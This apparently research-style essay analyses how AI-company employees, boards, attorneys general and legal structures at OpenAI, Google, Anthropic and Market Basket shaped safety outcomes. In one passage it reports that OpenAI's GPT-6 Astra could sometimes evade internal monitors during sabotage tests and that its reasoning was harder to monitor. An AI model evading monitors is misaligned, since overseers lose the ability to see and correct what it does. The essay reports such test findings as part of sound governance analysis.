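Google won a contract in September 2017 for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees had signed a letter of protest by early April, and more than 4,600 eventually signed a petition to cancel the contract, according to Firstpost. Firstpost also reported at least 13 resignations, while The Intercept (2018) reported nearly a dozen. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the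 contract when it ended in March 2019.

Google's executives had described Maven as a $9 million contract, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept reported. It was also part of Greene's major push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protest succeeded despite these commercial plans, which shows that staff can sometimes use their power for restraint.

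The Google protest is weaker evidence about the effect of people leaving. Only about a dozen people left, while thousands signed the letter and kept working, so most of the pressure came from employees who protested without resigning. The signatories hinted at further departures when they warned that the project could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Discover Magazine. But they did not say they would resign, and no published evidence shows how many departures Google's managers expected.

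The protesters' demand was also easier to meet than those of most safety researchers. Google could either renew the contract or let it end, and everyone would know by March 2019 which it had done. By letting it end, Google gave up revenue it had hoped for but kept all its existing products. It completed the work it had agreed to do and did not promise to refuse other military contracts.

Google had previously disavowed military work, and the employees who protested against Maven wanted it to leave a business it had only just entered. OpenAI's and Market Basket's employees also resisted a sudden change to the organisation they had joined. Large groups may find it easier to unite around what they already have, whether that is a chief executive or a company's refusal to work on weapons. A safety team that wants its employer to slow down is usually asking for a change. If so, exit and voice tend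 to preserve an organisation's existing course, and they favour commerce only where that course is already commercial.

After the protest, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed a letter against the deal. Google kept the agreement and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

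Staff made much the same demand of the same company, so something else must explain the opposite result. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. A researcher at Google DeepMind said that many colleagues did not know about the deal because the company had never clearly told them.

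Google's managers could also expect to lose more than in 2018 by refusing the Pentagon, as their staff wanted. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Fewer Google employees had signed than in 2018, and those who had signed had fewer ways to reach their colleagues.

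Google's agreement was also looser than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the policy institute LawAI, said it obliged Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asked, and lacked the guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain. But OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so he could not compare the two fully. OpenAI had faced customer boycotts and much more public criticism over its deal than Google had. This fits the view that outside attention, rather than employees' resignations, got OpenAI's terms changed, though the two companies may just have negotiated differently.

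### Limits of the comparison

These cases are well known partly because the disputes were public, so they leave out quiet threats that worked and large petitions that failed unnoticed. They can disprove a claim such as "small groups never get a response", but they can't show how often any kind of threat succeeds.

No two cases differ in only one respect. The 2014 and 2025 Market Basket cases come closest, with the same executive and much the same jobs, but the owners, the grievance and the board's preparation had changed. Stopping deliveries also hurts a supermarket within days, while an AI company can sell its existing models for months without new research. The table includes the two OpenAI episodes for comparison.

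| Case | Who took part | What they wanted | Whom they pressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Basket, 2014 | Thousands of 25,000 employees, with customers and suppliers | The return of the chief executive | The board and the family members who controlled it | He returned after a $1.6 billion buyout |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,600 signatories; about a dozen resigned | An end to the contract | Google's management | Google let the contract lapse in 2019 |
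| OpenAI, November 2023 | Nearly all of about 770 employees | Altman's return and a new board | The board | Altman returned within days, with a mostly new board |
| OpenAI safety staff, from 2024 | A few people at a time | Mostly general caution, or more computing power | Managers before leaving, the public afterwards | No comparable concession |
| Meta's hiring from OpenAI, 2025 | Seven named researchers | No known policy demand; they accepted other jobs | Nobody | OpenAI promised to revise pay |
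| Market Basket, 2025 | Suspended executives and their supporters; no mass walkout | The return of the chief executive | The board, through employees and the public | The board fired him, and a court upheld its decision |
| Kalinowski, OpenAI, 2026 | One manager | More deliberation over military use | The public, after resigning | No known change; OpenAI had tightened the surveillance terms five days earlier |
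| Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026 | About 1,000 signatories | No military use of Google's AI | Google's management | Google kept the agreement |

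## Court filings and official decisions: what former staff achieved after leaving

Former OpenAI staff can no longer threaten to quit, but they can take what they know to courts and officials. They had an unusually good opportunity to do so in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to change its legal structure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had the power to obstruct the change.

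In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The new company would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and support charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board still had the legal power to replace OpenAI's chief executive after November 2023, though it had found that power hard to use. The plan would have removed that power.

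### The brief and the Musk verdict

On April 11, 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, asked a federal judge to let them file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief is a document in which outsiders offer a court information or arguments. Most of the twelve had worked on AI safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). The group accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to the company.

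One of the twelve, Todor Markov, added a three-page declaration about the agreements that had stopped departing employees from criticising OpenAI. He said Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the agreements. Markov had come to see the OpenAI Charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic recruits and put no real check on the company's growth. OpenAI did not respond directly to his claim about Altman.

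Markov worked for Anthropic by then, so he was not a disinterested witness. But he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. Under the superstakeholder argument, someone with so much equity would be expected to side with the business, but Markov did the opposite, at least after leaving.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers turned down the brief while deciding whether to dismiss some of Musk's claims before trial. She wrote that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues in front of her. She did not address whether the former employees were right. Facts normally reach a jury through witnesses, and Campbell testified at the trial a year later.

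The trial also left open whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claim because he had sued too late. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. The delay was Musk's, so the former employees could not have changed the verdict. Anyone who supported his case also risked looking like a competitor's ally, since Musk owned a rival AI company and OpenAI had countersued, accusing him of trying to slow its business for his own benefit.

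### The letter to the attorneys general

Twelve days after the brief, more than 30 people published *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to the two attorneys general. Nine of them were former OpenAI employees. Five of those nine had also joined the brief, so 16 former employees backed at least one of the two documents. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

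*Not for Private Gain* treats building AGI as only one means to the nonprofit's legal purpose. The signatories argued that control over a leading AI company was worth more to this purpose than any sum of money, so the directors could not lawfully trade it for shares. They also warned that the plan would reduce the attorneys general's own authority. If control passed to a public benefit corporation, only its shareholders could sue over how the board balanced profit against the public good, and they would be more likely to complain about too little profit than too much.

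The letter asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. It also asked them to find out why the safeguards Altman praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles a year later.

This was a much better demand than any the departing safety staff had made of OpenAI's managers, because it named a specific result and went to officials who could block the plan. OpenAI also had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment round led by the Japanese company SoftBank, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. An attorney general's objection could therefore put that money at risk, unlike a policy researcher's resignation.

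OpenAI replied that the plan would make the nonprofit stronger. It pointed out that the new company would have a legal form similar to Anthropic's, and said that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic. The letter's organisers answered that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked there.

### OpenAI's reversal

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still planned to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general.

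The announcement came 12 days after the open letter, but that timing is weak evidence that the signatories caused it, because official scrutiny had begun months earlier. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news that OpenAI planned to convert. That was more than six months before any of the former employees' filings and before OpenAI had published its plan. Her office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had also asked Bonta to halt the restructuring about two weeks before the letter appeared.

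The former employees did not start the official scrutiny, and OpenAI had probably begun to reconsider before they wrote. Their letter could still have made it harder for the attorneys general to approve the original plan, because people who had worked at OpenAI were now saying publicly that it broke the company's promises. But the letter's best evidence came from OpenAI's founding documents and Altman's testimony, which were already public, so a lawyer in either office could have found it without help. The former employees' influence on the result cannot be separated from everyone else's, but it was probably smaller than that of the officials who could reject the plan.

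### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general spent nearly six more months on the revised plan. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it. On October 28, 2025, she announced that she would not object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. By then she and Bonta had obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, wrote the statement with three allies from advocacy groups. The table draws on their comparison.

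| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the company | Full, including its management | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | It appoints the directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Attorneys general can oversee | Yes | No | Yes, for the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed conditions |
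| Nonprofit governs any AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, plus a possible further share |

The open letter had listed six safeguards at risk. The Charter's promise to assist a safer project and the commitment to a board with a majority of independent directors survived. The mission's priority over profit and the directors' enforceable duty to the public survived in part, and now apply mainly to safety and security. The profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI did not survive. This is a respectable result for people who had left the company, although the attorneys general could have taken the same list of safeguards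 from Altman's testimony to Congress.

The rule about the mission changes what directors may consider. Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost the company $2 billion and make a serious cyberattack somewhat less likely. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh the money against the risk. OpenAI's directors have to ignore the loss to shareholders and ask only which choice serves the mission. They could still argue that the mission needs the $2 billion to pay for research, which would be hard to disprove. The rule also does not expressly cover other areas where commerce and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

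The nonprofit's control has weak points too. It alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If every share has one vote, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake means that removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 percent of the other shareholders' votes. That protection will shrink if OpenAI issues more shares. A more immediate problem is that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect. Not For Private Gain warned that if these people came to think mainly as company directors, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them would mean almost nothing.

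The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Hedley and the other writers feared that this would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed when caution might be better for the public.

The attorneys general now watch OpenAI more closely than before. Senior executives must be available to meet their offices every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights, and pay for experts to help the two offices examine it. In 2023, nobody outside the company had both the authority and a standing reason to side with the board. But the conditions don't address the threat that defeated the board, because employees can still leave together.

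### The Safety and Security Committee

On May 28, 2024, eleven days after Jan Leike explained why he had resigned, OpenAI's board set up a committee that can now halt a release. At first, the committee was to advise the full board, and Altman was one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) predicted that his role would attract scrutiny after Leike's criticism.

By September 2024 the committee had completed a 90-day review and recommended that it become independent. Zico Kolter became its chair, and the members Peters listed in The Verge did not include Altman. It also gained authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

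Of OpenAI's changes in 2024, the safety committee is the best candidate for a lasting concession to the safety staff who had left. The timing fits, and Altman's departure from the committee addressed an obvious criticism. But no former employee is known to have asked for such a committee, and OpenAI may have been planning one before Leike resigned. The committee also did not restore the computing power his team had wanted.

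The attorneys general made the committee's existing power harder to take away. Under their conditions, the committee has to remain part of the nonprofit, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so it does not have to prove that managers have broken a rule. The exact limits of its authority are unclear because the September 2024 document that apparently defines them is not public.

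No known public record shows the committee using this power, although OpenAI made at least three decisions in 2026 that should have concerned the committee. In August the company slowed the development of Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities, until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and suggests that no leading laboratory had made such a commitment over cyber risks before.

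OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse and reports that Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most tests. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Reasonable people could disagree about releasing such a model. The overview explains the decision in seven points and does not mention the committee.

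Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI presented the decision as its own.

The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch report. Yet Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's response to them.

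The committee's veto can work without being used, because managers who expect a refusal may withdraw a model first, or a member may warn them privately. The public record would look the same if the committee had simply approved whatever managers proposed. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasoning at the time of each major release, which would help them distinguish the two cases. It also asked for full-time committee staff, since part-time directors can hardly supervise thousands of employees by themselves.

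### A former safety researcher on the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, giving a former member of OpenAI's safety staff formal power over the company. He can also attend meetings of the company's board as an observer, but he has no vote there. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later tested AI models for the American government.

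Christiano joined OpenAI's board without softening his views on AI risk. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour they could verify, and said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

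He published this statement the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but OpenAI is very unlikely to have recruited a director overnight. Christiano's appointment more likely resulted from a requirement set by the attorneys general, who had given the nonprofit until late October 2026 to have at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board. Kolter was the first, and Christiano appears to be the second. The Foundation connected his appointment with the new structure and credited both attorneys general with strengthening it.

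Christiano now has a vote on whether a model is released, which no safety team at OpenAI ever had. Broccardo and colleagues' argument for voice over exit depends on a binding vote of this kind, although theirs belongs to shareholders. But the existing directors chose Christiano five years after he left, and his resignation did not win him the seat. They could have met the same condition with somebody less worried. He also has only one vote among several, and the committee would gain little from a veto if the full board is determined to replace the committee's members.

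### Rivals that former staff founded

Other former OpenAI staff started competing companies. Dario Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company after the board crisis. A competitor gives researchers who dislike OpenAI's approach somewhere else to work. It can also put pressure on OpenAI that a resignation does not, as Anthropic did with its offer to outside evaluators.

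Competition also makes it harder for laboratories to be cautious. OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that the last stages of building AGI could become a race without time for adequate precautions, and each additional laboratory at the frontier makes such a race more likely. Former staff who start a laboratory may make its products safer than OpenAI's and still leave both companies with less time for safety work.

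Anthropic's example even helped OpenAI defend the plan the former employees opposed. In April 2025 OpenAI twice told Goldman that it was only adopting the legal form that Anthropic and xAI already used. Anthropic was a more reassuring precedent than xAI alone because former OpenAI researchers had founded it with safety in mind. Unlike OpenAI, neither competitor had to give up control by a nonprofit to use that form.

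## Legal scholarship: what safety teams and mission boards could do

The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote into their legal documents mainly restrain investors and do little about employees who can leave or directors who use their power badly. Legal scholars have suggested changes to pay, borrowing and board committees that might help with the first problem, and one clause at Anthropic addresses the second. Most of these ideas are untried, so the best way to test them is to ask what each would have changed in November 2023 and during the safety departures that followed.

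### Pay and debt that depend on safety

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that equity gives employees a reason to push a company towards profit, and its first suggestion is to change what the equity rewards. Some companies already tie their chief executive's pay to goals such as lower carbon emissions. They often use performance share units, which pay out a number of shares that depends on results over about three years. An AI company could give its staff more shares if it met its safety goals and avoided accidents, and fewer if it did not.

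Suppose an employee will get 1,000 shares if the company meets its safety goals and 500 if it misses them. At $100 a share, meeting the goals is worth an extra $50,000. But if a reckless launch would miss the goals and lift the price to $250, the employee's 500 shares would be worth $125,000, more than the $100,000 that 1,000 shares would be worth at the old price. Halving the award therefore stops discouraging a risky choice once that choice would more than double the share price. OpenAI's valuation nearly tripled in the year to February 2024, though nobody can say how much of that depended on taking risks.

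In November 2023 this kind of pay would have made little difference. The staff feared that OpenAI would collapse, which would have made any number of shares worthless. It might have helped the Superalignment team if executives had stood to lose shares for withholding the computing power they had promised, but someone would first have had to define "20 percent over four years."

The chapter acknowledges this measurement problem. Boards usually set executives' pay, and a board that has drifted from its mission could choose easy targets. The chapter cites research which found that executives in existing pay schemes nearly always met their social and environmental goals. It therefore argues for an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. It also raises the question of who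 would police the referee. Anthropic's stockholders can sue the trustees, but are unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable risk. At OpenAI, a referee who cut the pay of 700 people might have provoked the same threat to leave that defeated the board.

Timing is another difficulty. A company may discover within months that its model is biased, but if a researcher's work contributes to a disaster ten years later, the researcher will already have received the shares. The company could make everyone wait longer for their shares, but recruits would then prefer employers that paid sooner.

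The chapter also suggests paying staff and suppliers in cash borrowed from lenders who care about the mission. The company would not have to repay one kind of debt, the corporate social responsibility bond, if it met its social goals. Another kind, FLY paper ("flexible low yield"), carries low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would reduce existing shareholders' stakes in the company.

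The penalty has to be large to matter. If a company has 100 shares and its FLY paper converts into 25 more, someone who owned 1 percent then owns 0.8 percent. Existing shareholders still gain if dropping the mission raises the company's value by more than 25 percent. A slightly smaller rise would be enough, since conversion also cancels the debt.

Paying OpenAI's staff in cash instead of equity would have removed one reason to sign the letter in 2023, but not the fear of losing their jobs. It would also have been very expensive. Brad Lightcap estimated that employees' equity was worth $25 billion, nearly twice the most that Microsoft had committed to invest. OpenAI would not have needed that much cash when it first granted the shares, but recruits would have wanted some extra pay for giving up the chance of such a gain.

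In the case of the 2024 departures, the outcome would have depended on how the debt contract defined abandoning the mission. Lenders could have pointed to the closure of the Superalignment team. OpenAI would have answered, as it did at the time, that it was integrating the team's work with the rest of its research.

The chapter objects mainly that too few people would buy such debt. Startups cannot sell securities to the general public, and OpenAI had already said that donations and capped profits could not pay for AGI. The objection weakens once a company lists on a stock exchange, as Anthropic applied to do in October 2026, because ordinary savers could then lend to it too, though they would still have to accept low returns on very large sums. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is a serious threat not to leave the problem to companies' private arrangements.

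### A safety committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) took the resignations of May 2024 as a sign that OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit and a business was not working. They want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in the subject. They would recommend safety rules to the full board, require regular audits and set up a system for holding managers to the rules.

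Fan and Nguyen modelled the committee on the audit committees of public companies, which oversee financial statements and handle complaints about accounting. They admit it would cost startups money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies the expense. They suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of willing experts. That seems a weak way to ensure independence, since the association represents the investors whose companies the experts would have to restrain.

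OpenAI's directors could have used such a committee before they dismissed Altman. Tasha McCauley complained that he had stalled on adding a safety expert to the board, and a legal requirement would have taken that decision away from him. Audits might also have settled whether he had misreported safety reviews, and given the directors a document to show the staff. But once the employees had threatened to leave, three more experts on the board could not have replaced them.

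In 2024 the committee that Fan and Nguyen describe would have let Jan Leike's team complain to someone above the managers who were refusing its requests. The committee could have asked for the figures on computing power and told the full board that OpenAI was not keeping its promise. But it could only have made recommendations, which the board could have ignored. OpenAI's present committee has more power, because it can stop a release.

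A law has an advantage over anything a single company does because it puts the same burden on competitors. It would lose much of this advantage if only a few states passed it, since companies can choose where to incorporate.

### When a mission board does too much

Critics of mission boards usually expect them to give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter worry that such boards may also do too much and harm their own cause. Their main example comes from the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.

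The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave it an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, by the board's account, it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont by objecting to the plan.

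In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's board decided, against Unilever's wishes, not to renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors objected to sales in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders, but Israeli law did not allow the licensee to refuse customers there while selling in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments, and the licensee sued. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although the company had also just published disappointing results.

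The directors' attempt to stop the licensee's sales led Unilever to give him permanent rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand in a June 2022 settlement. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit disqualified the chair and two others, and the rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

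Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors nearly destroyed the investors' stake, Altman returned, and several safety-minded researchers later left. They doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might not have questioned Altman's conduct on safety. Two failures are weak evidence about how mission boards behave in general, and one of the two boards had worked for 20 years.

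The two boards also lost for different reasons. The Ben & Jerry's directors had no authority to run the business, so its owner bypassed them. More legal power might have saved them, but it would not have helped OpenAI's directors, who already had nearly all the legal power and still lost to the staff and Microsoft.

However, a board that always yields cannot protect the mission. Investors and staff will rarely object when caution requires little sacrifice, so a mission board matters most when it refuses something they want. If executives expect it to back down whenever enough people threaten to leave, they can prepare the threat in advance. Fried and Reiter accept that guardians who fear removal may do too little. They add that engineers' ability to take an abandoned project to another company, or start their own, may also deter OpenAI's present directors from slowing its work at all.

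The factory in Vermont suggests a middle course. The board got its way by objecting privately to one decision that Unilever could reverse without losing much. A single example from an ice cream company proves little, but it fits the bargaining theory. A board that delays one release asks investors and staff to give up much less than a board that removes their chief executive, so fewer of them have reason to threaten the board.

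### Anthropic's removal clause

Anthropic's founders gave investors a way to remove an overreaching board without a walkout. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect four of its seven directors. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, so they could presumably dismiss the trustees too. Fried and Reiter call this a kill switch. Anthropic's legal advisers called it "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and said that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

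Nobody outside knows how large the majority must be. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, 2026) found no such power in the company's latest certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. One of the trust's four board seats was also empty in October 2026, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

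At OpenAI in 2023, a clause like this would have let Microsoft, the other investors and employees with shares vote the directors out. Altman would probably still have returned, but the company would not have come as close to collapse. The directors might also have consulted investors first, or not acted at all. The clause would not have helped the safety staff in 2024, because it lets stockholders dismiss guardians who are too cautious but gives nobody a similar power over guardians who are too lax.

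Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the trustees alone when humanity really is at risk, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. That assumes investors would recognise the risk. The hardest disputes will probably be about whether the danger is real, and investors stand to lose money if they believe it is.

Anthropic's planned share sale may change who controls the clause. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one of them to the public. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share. If the trust agreement counts those votes, stockholders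 could not remove the trustees without the founders' support. If the threshold were 75 percent, the founders could remove the trustees with only about half of the remaining votes. A chief executive in Altman's position could then defeat the directors much more easily than by organising a staff letter.

If the agreement counts each share equally, the founders have far less influence. Fried and Reiter estimate that the founders hold slightly under 2 percent each, or less than 14 percent together. The founders could then block a removal only if it required more than about 86 percent of the shares.

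OpenAI's safeguards could also change, even though the company has no removal clause. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

### What safety staff could do

The practical suggestions below are inferences from the disputes at OpenAI, Google and Market Basket and from the bargaining models. None of these scholars proposes them, and no one has shown that they work.

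Safety researchers who are ready to resign would probably gain more by first making a joint demand, with a deadline, for something that one person can order. If all 25 members of the Superalignment team had said they would resign on March 2 unless they had 5 percent of OpenAI's computing power by March 1, managers would have had to choose between meeting the demand and losing the team. The team would also have known by the deadline whether it had won.

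Such a demand should be modest, because losing a small team may not harm the company enough to force a major concession. The best time to make it is when the company needs the team's work, for instance shortly before a release that depends on its tests.

The researchers would risk their jobs and any shares they had not yet earned. If the company refused and they stayed, managers would be less likely to believe them next time. If they left, the company might release the model without their tests, which would damage the cause they were trying to help. Product engineers who walk out rarely face that problem. The company might also dismiss the organisers as soon as it heard of the plan, or welcome the whole team's departure.

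Allies among other researchers would make a safety team's threat to leave harder to dismiss. In the earlier example where losses grow with the square of the share who leave, the loss rises from 0.09 to about 10.9 if another 30 percent of the staff leave with a safety team of 3 percent, enough to win many small concessions. Concern does reach well beyond the safety teams, as 394 OpenAI employees showed by signing the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development.

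Other staff are more likely to join if the demand protects them too. The exit agreements of 2024 threatened every employee's shares, and OpenAI changed them quickly. A clear rule on which safety concerns employees may discuss with outsiders could have similar appeal. However, members of a broad alliance may agree only on a mild demand, or sign but refuse to leave, and managers can offer the most valuable members more money to stay. An employer willing to hire the whole group, as Microsoft was in 2023, would help, although a safety team that moved to a competitor would no longer be monitoring OpenAI from the inside.

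### What a mission board could do

OpenAI's directors had a better legal position than any safety team, but they had barely prepared for the reaction. A board that plans to dismiss a chief executive could first find a successor who knows the reasons, accepts them and has the support of several senior managers. Mira Murati met only the first of these conditions. Finding such a successor makes the plan harder to keep secret, because each person the board consults might warn the chief executive, who could then start organising opposition. The successor might also change sides once the staff reacted.

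The board could also have a public explanation ready on the first day, such as a short list of dated incidents. OpenAI's directors never gave staff such an explanation during the crisis. Publishing one could have exposed the people who supplied the evidence and led Altman to sue, and it might still not have convinced the staff.

To win the staff's support, the directors would have had to deal with employees' money and jobs. They could have tried to get the buyers of employees' shares to commit to the purchase no matter who ran the company, and asked Microsoft to guarantee OpenAI's computing power. But investors would have learned of the plan and could have demanded something in return, perhaps that Altman keep his job. If the board had needed investors' approval before acting, it would have given up part of the independence it was meant to have.

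Suspending a chief executive with pay during an investigation is a smaller step than dismissal. Market Basket's board did this to Arthur T. Demoulas in 2025, and the investigation gave it time to collect evidence. OpenAI's board could have used the time to hear Altman's side, which it never did. But a suspended executive also has weeks to rally supporters while the company lacks direction. Demoulas's supporters tried to help him and failed, but the majority owners backed the board.

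Preparation cannot guarantee that the staff will stay, so directors should decide beforehand how much of the company they are prepared to lose, and over which issues. If they would reinstate the chief executive once most employees threatened to leave, they would do better to delay a product or order an audit, and reserve dismissal for a case in which they would not reverse it.

### If AI does more of the research

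All this advice assumes that AI companies depend on people who can leave, and they may soon depend on them less. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot examine much of the reasoning.

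METR measured the pace of progress, which can rise while a company still depends on its staff. Suppose a researcher who directs AI agents now gets through two months' work in one. If the researcher is away for a month and nobody else can direct the agents, the company loses twice as much work as before, but it loses almost none if the agents can carry on alone. A faster pace therefore strengthens some employees' threats to leave and weakens others', depending on how hard each employee still is to replace.

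AI will probably replace people first on tasks that someone can specify clearly, since METR found the models improving quickly on those tasks. A threat to quit from hundreds of ordinary engineers would then worry a board less than it did in 2023, while the few people who choose the research questions and judge the results might gain leverage. Safety researchers who run standard tests would lose leverage, but those who must approve a release would keep it for as long as the company or the law required a person's approval. Safety staff therefore have a reason to seek such a rule while they still have some bargaining power.

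Automation could also help a mission board. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could have taken most of its research ability to Microsoft. If AI systems do most of the research, more of that ability stays with whoever controls the models and the computers. On paper the models belong to a company whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints, so the Foundation could dismiss a chief executive with less fear of a walkout. It would still need computing power from suppliers such as Microsoft, and their threats would matter more as the staff's leverage shrank. Directors who no longer feared losing their researchers would also have less reason to heed their warnings about safety.
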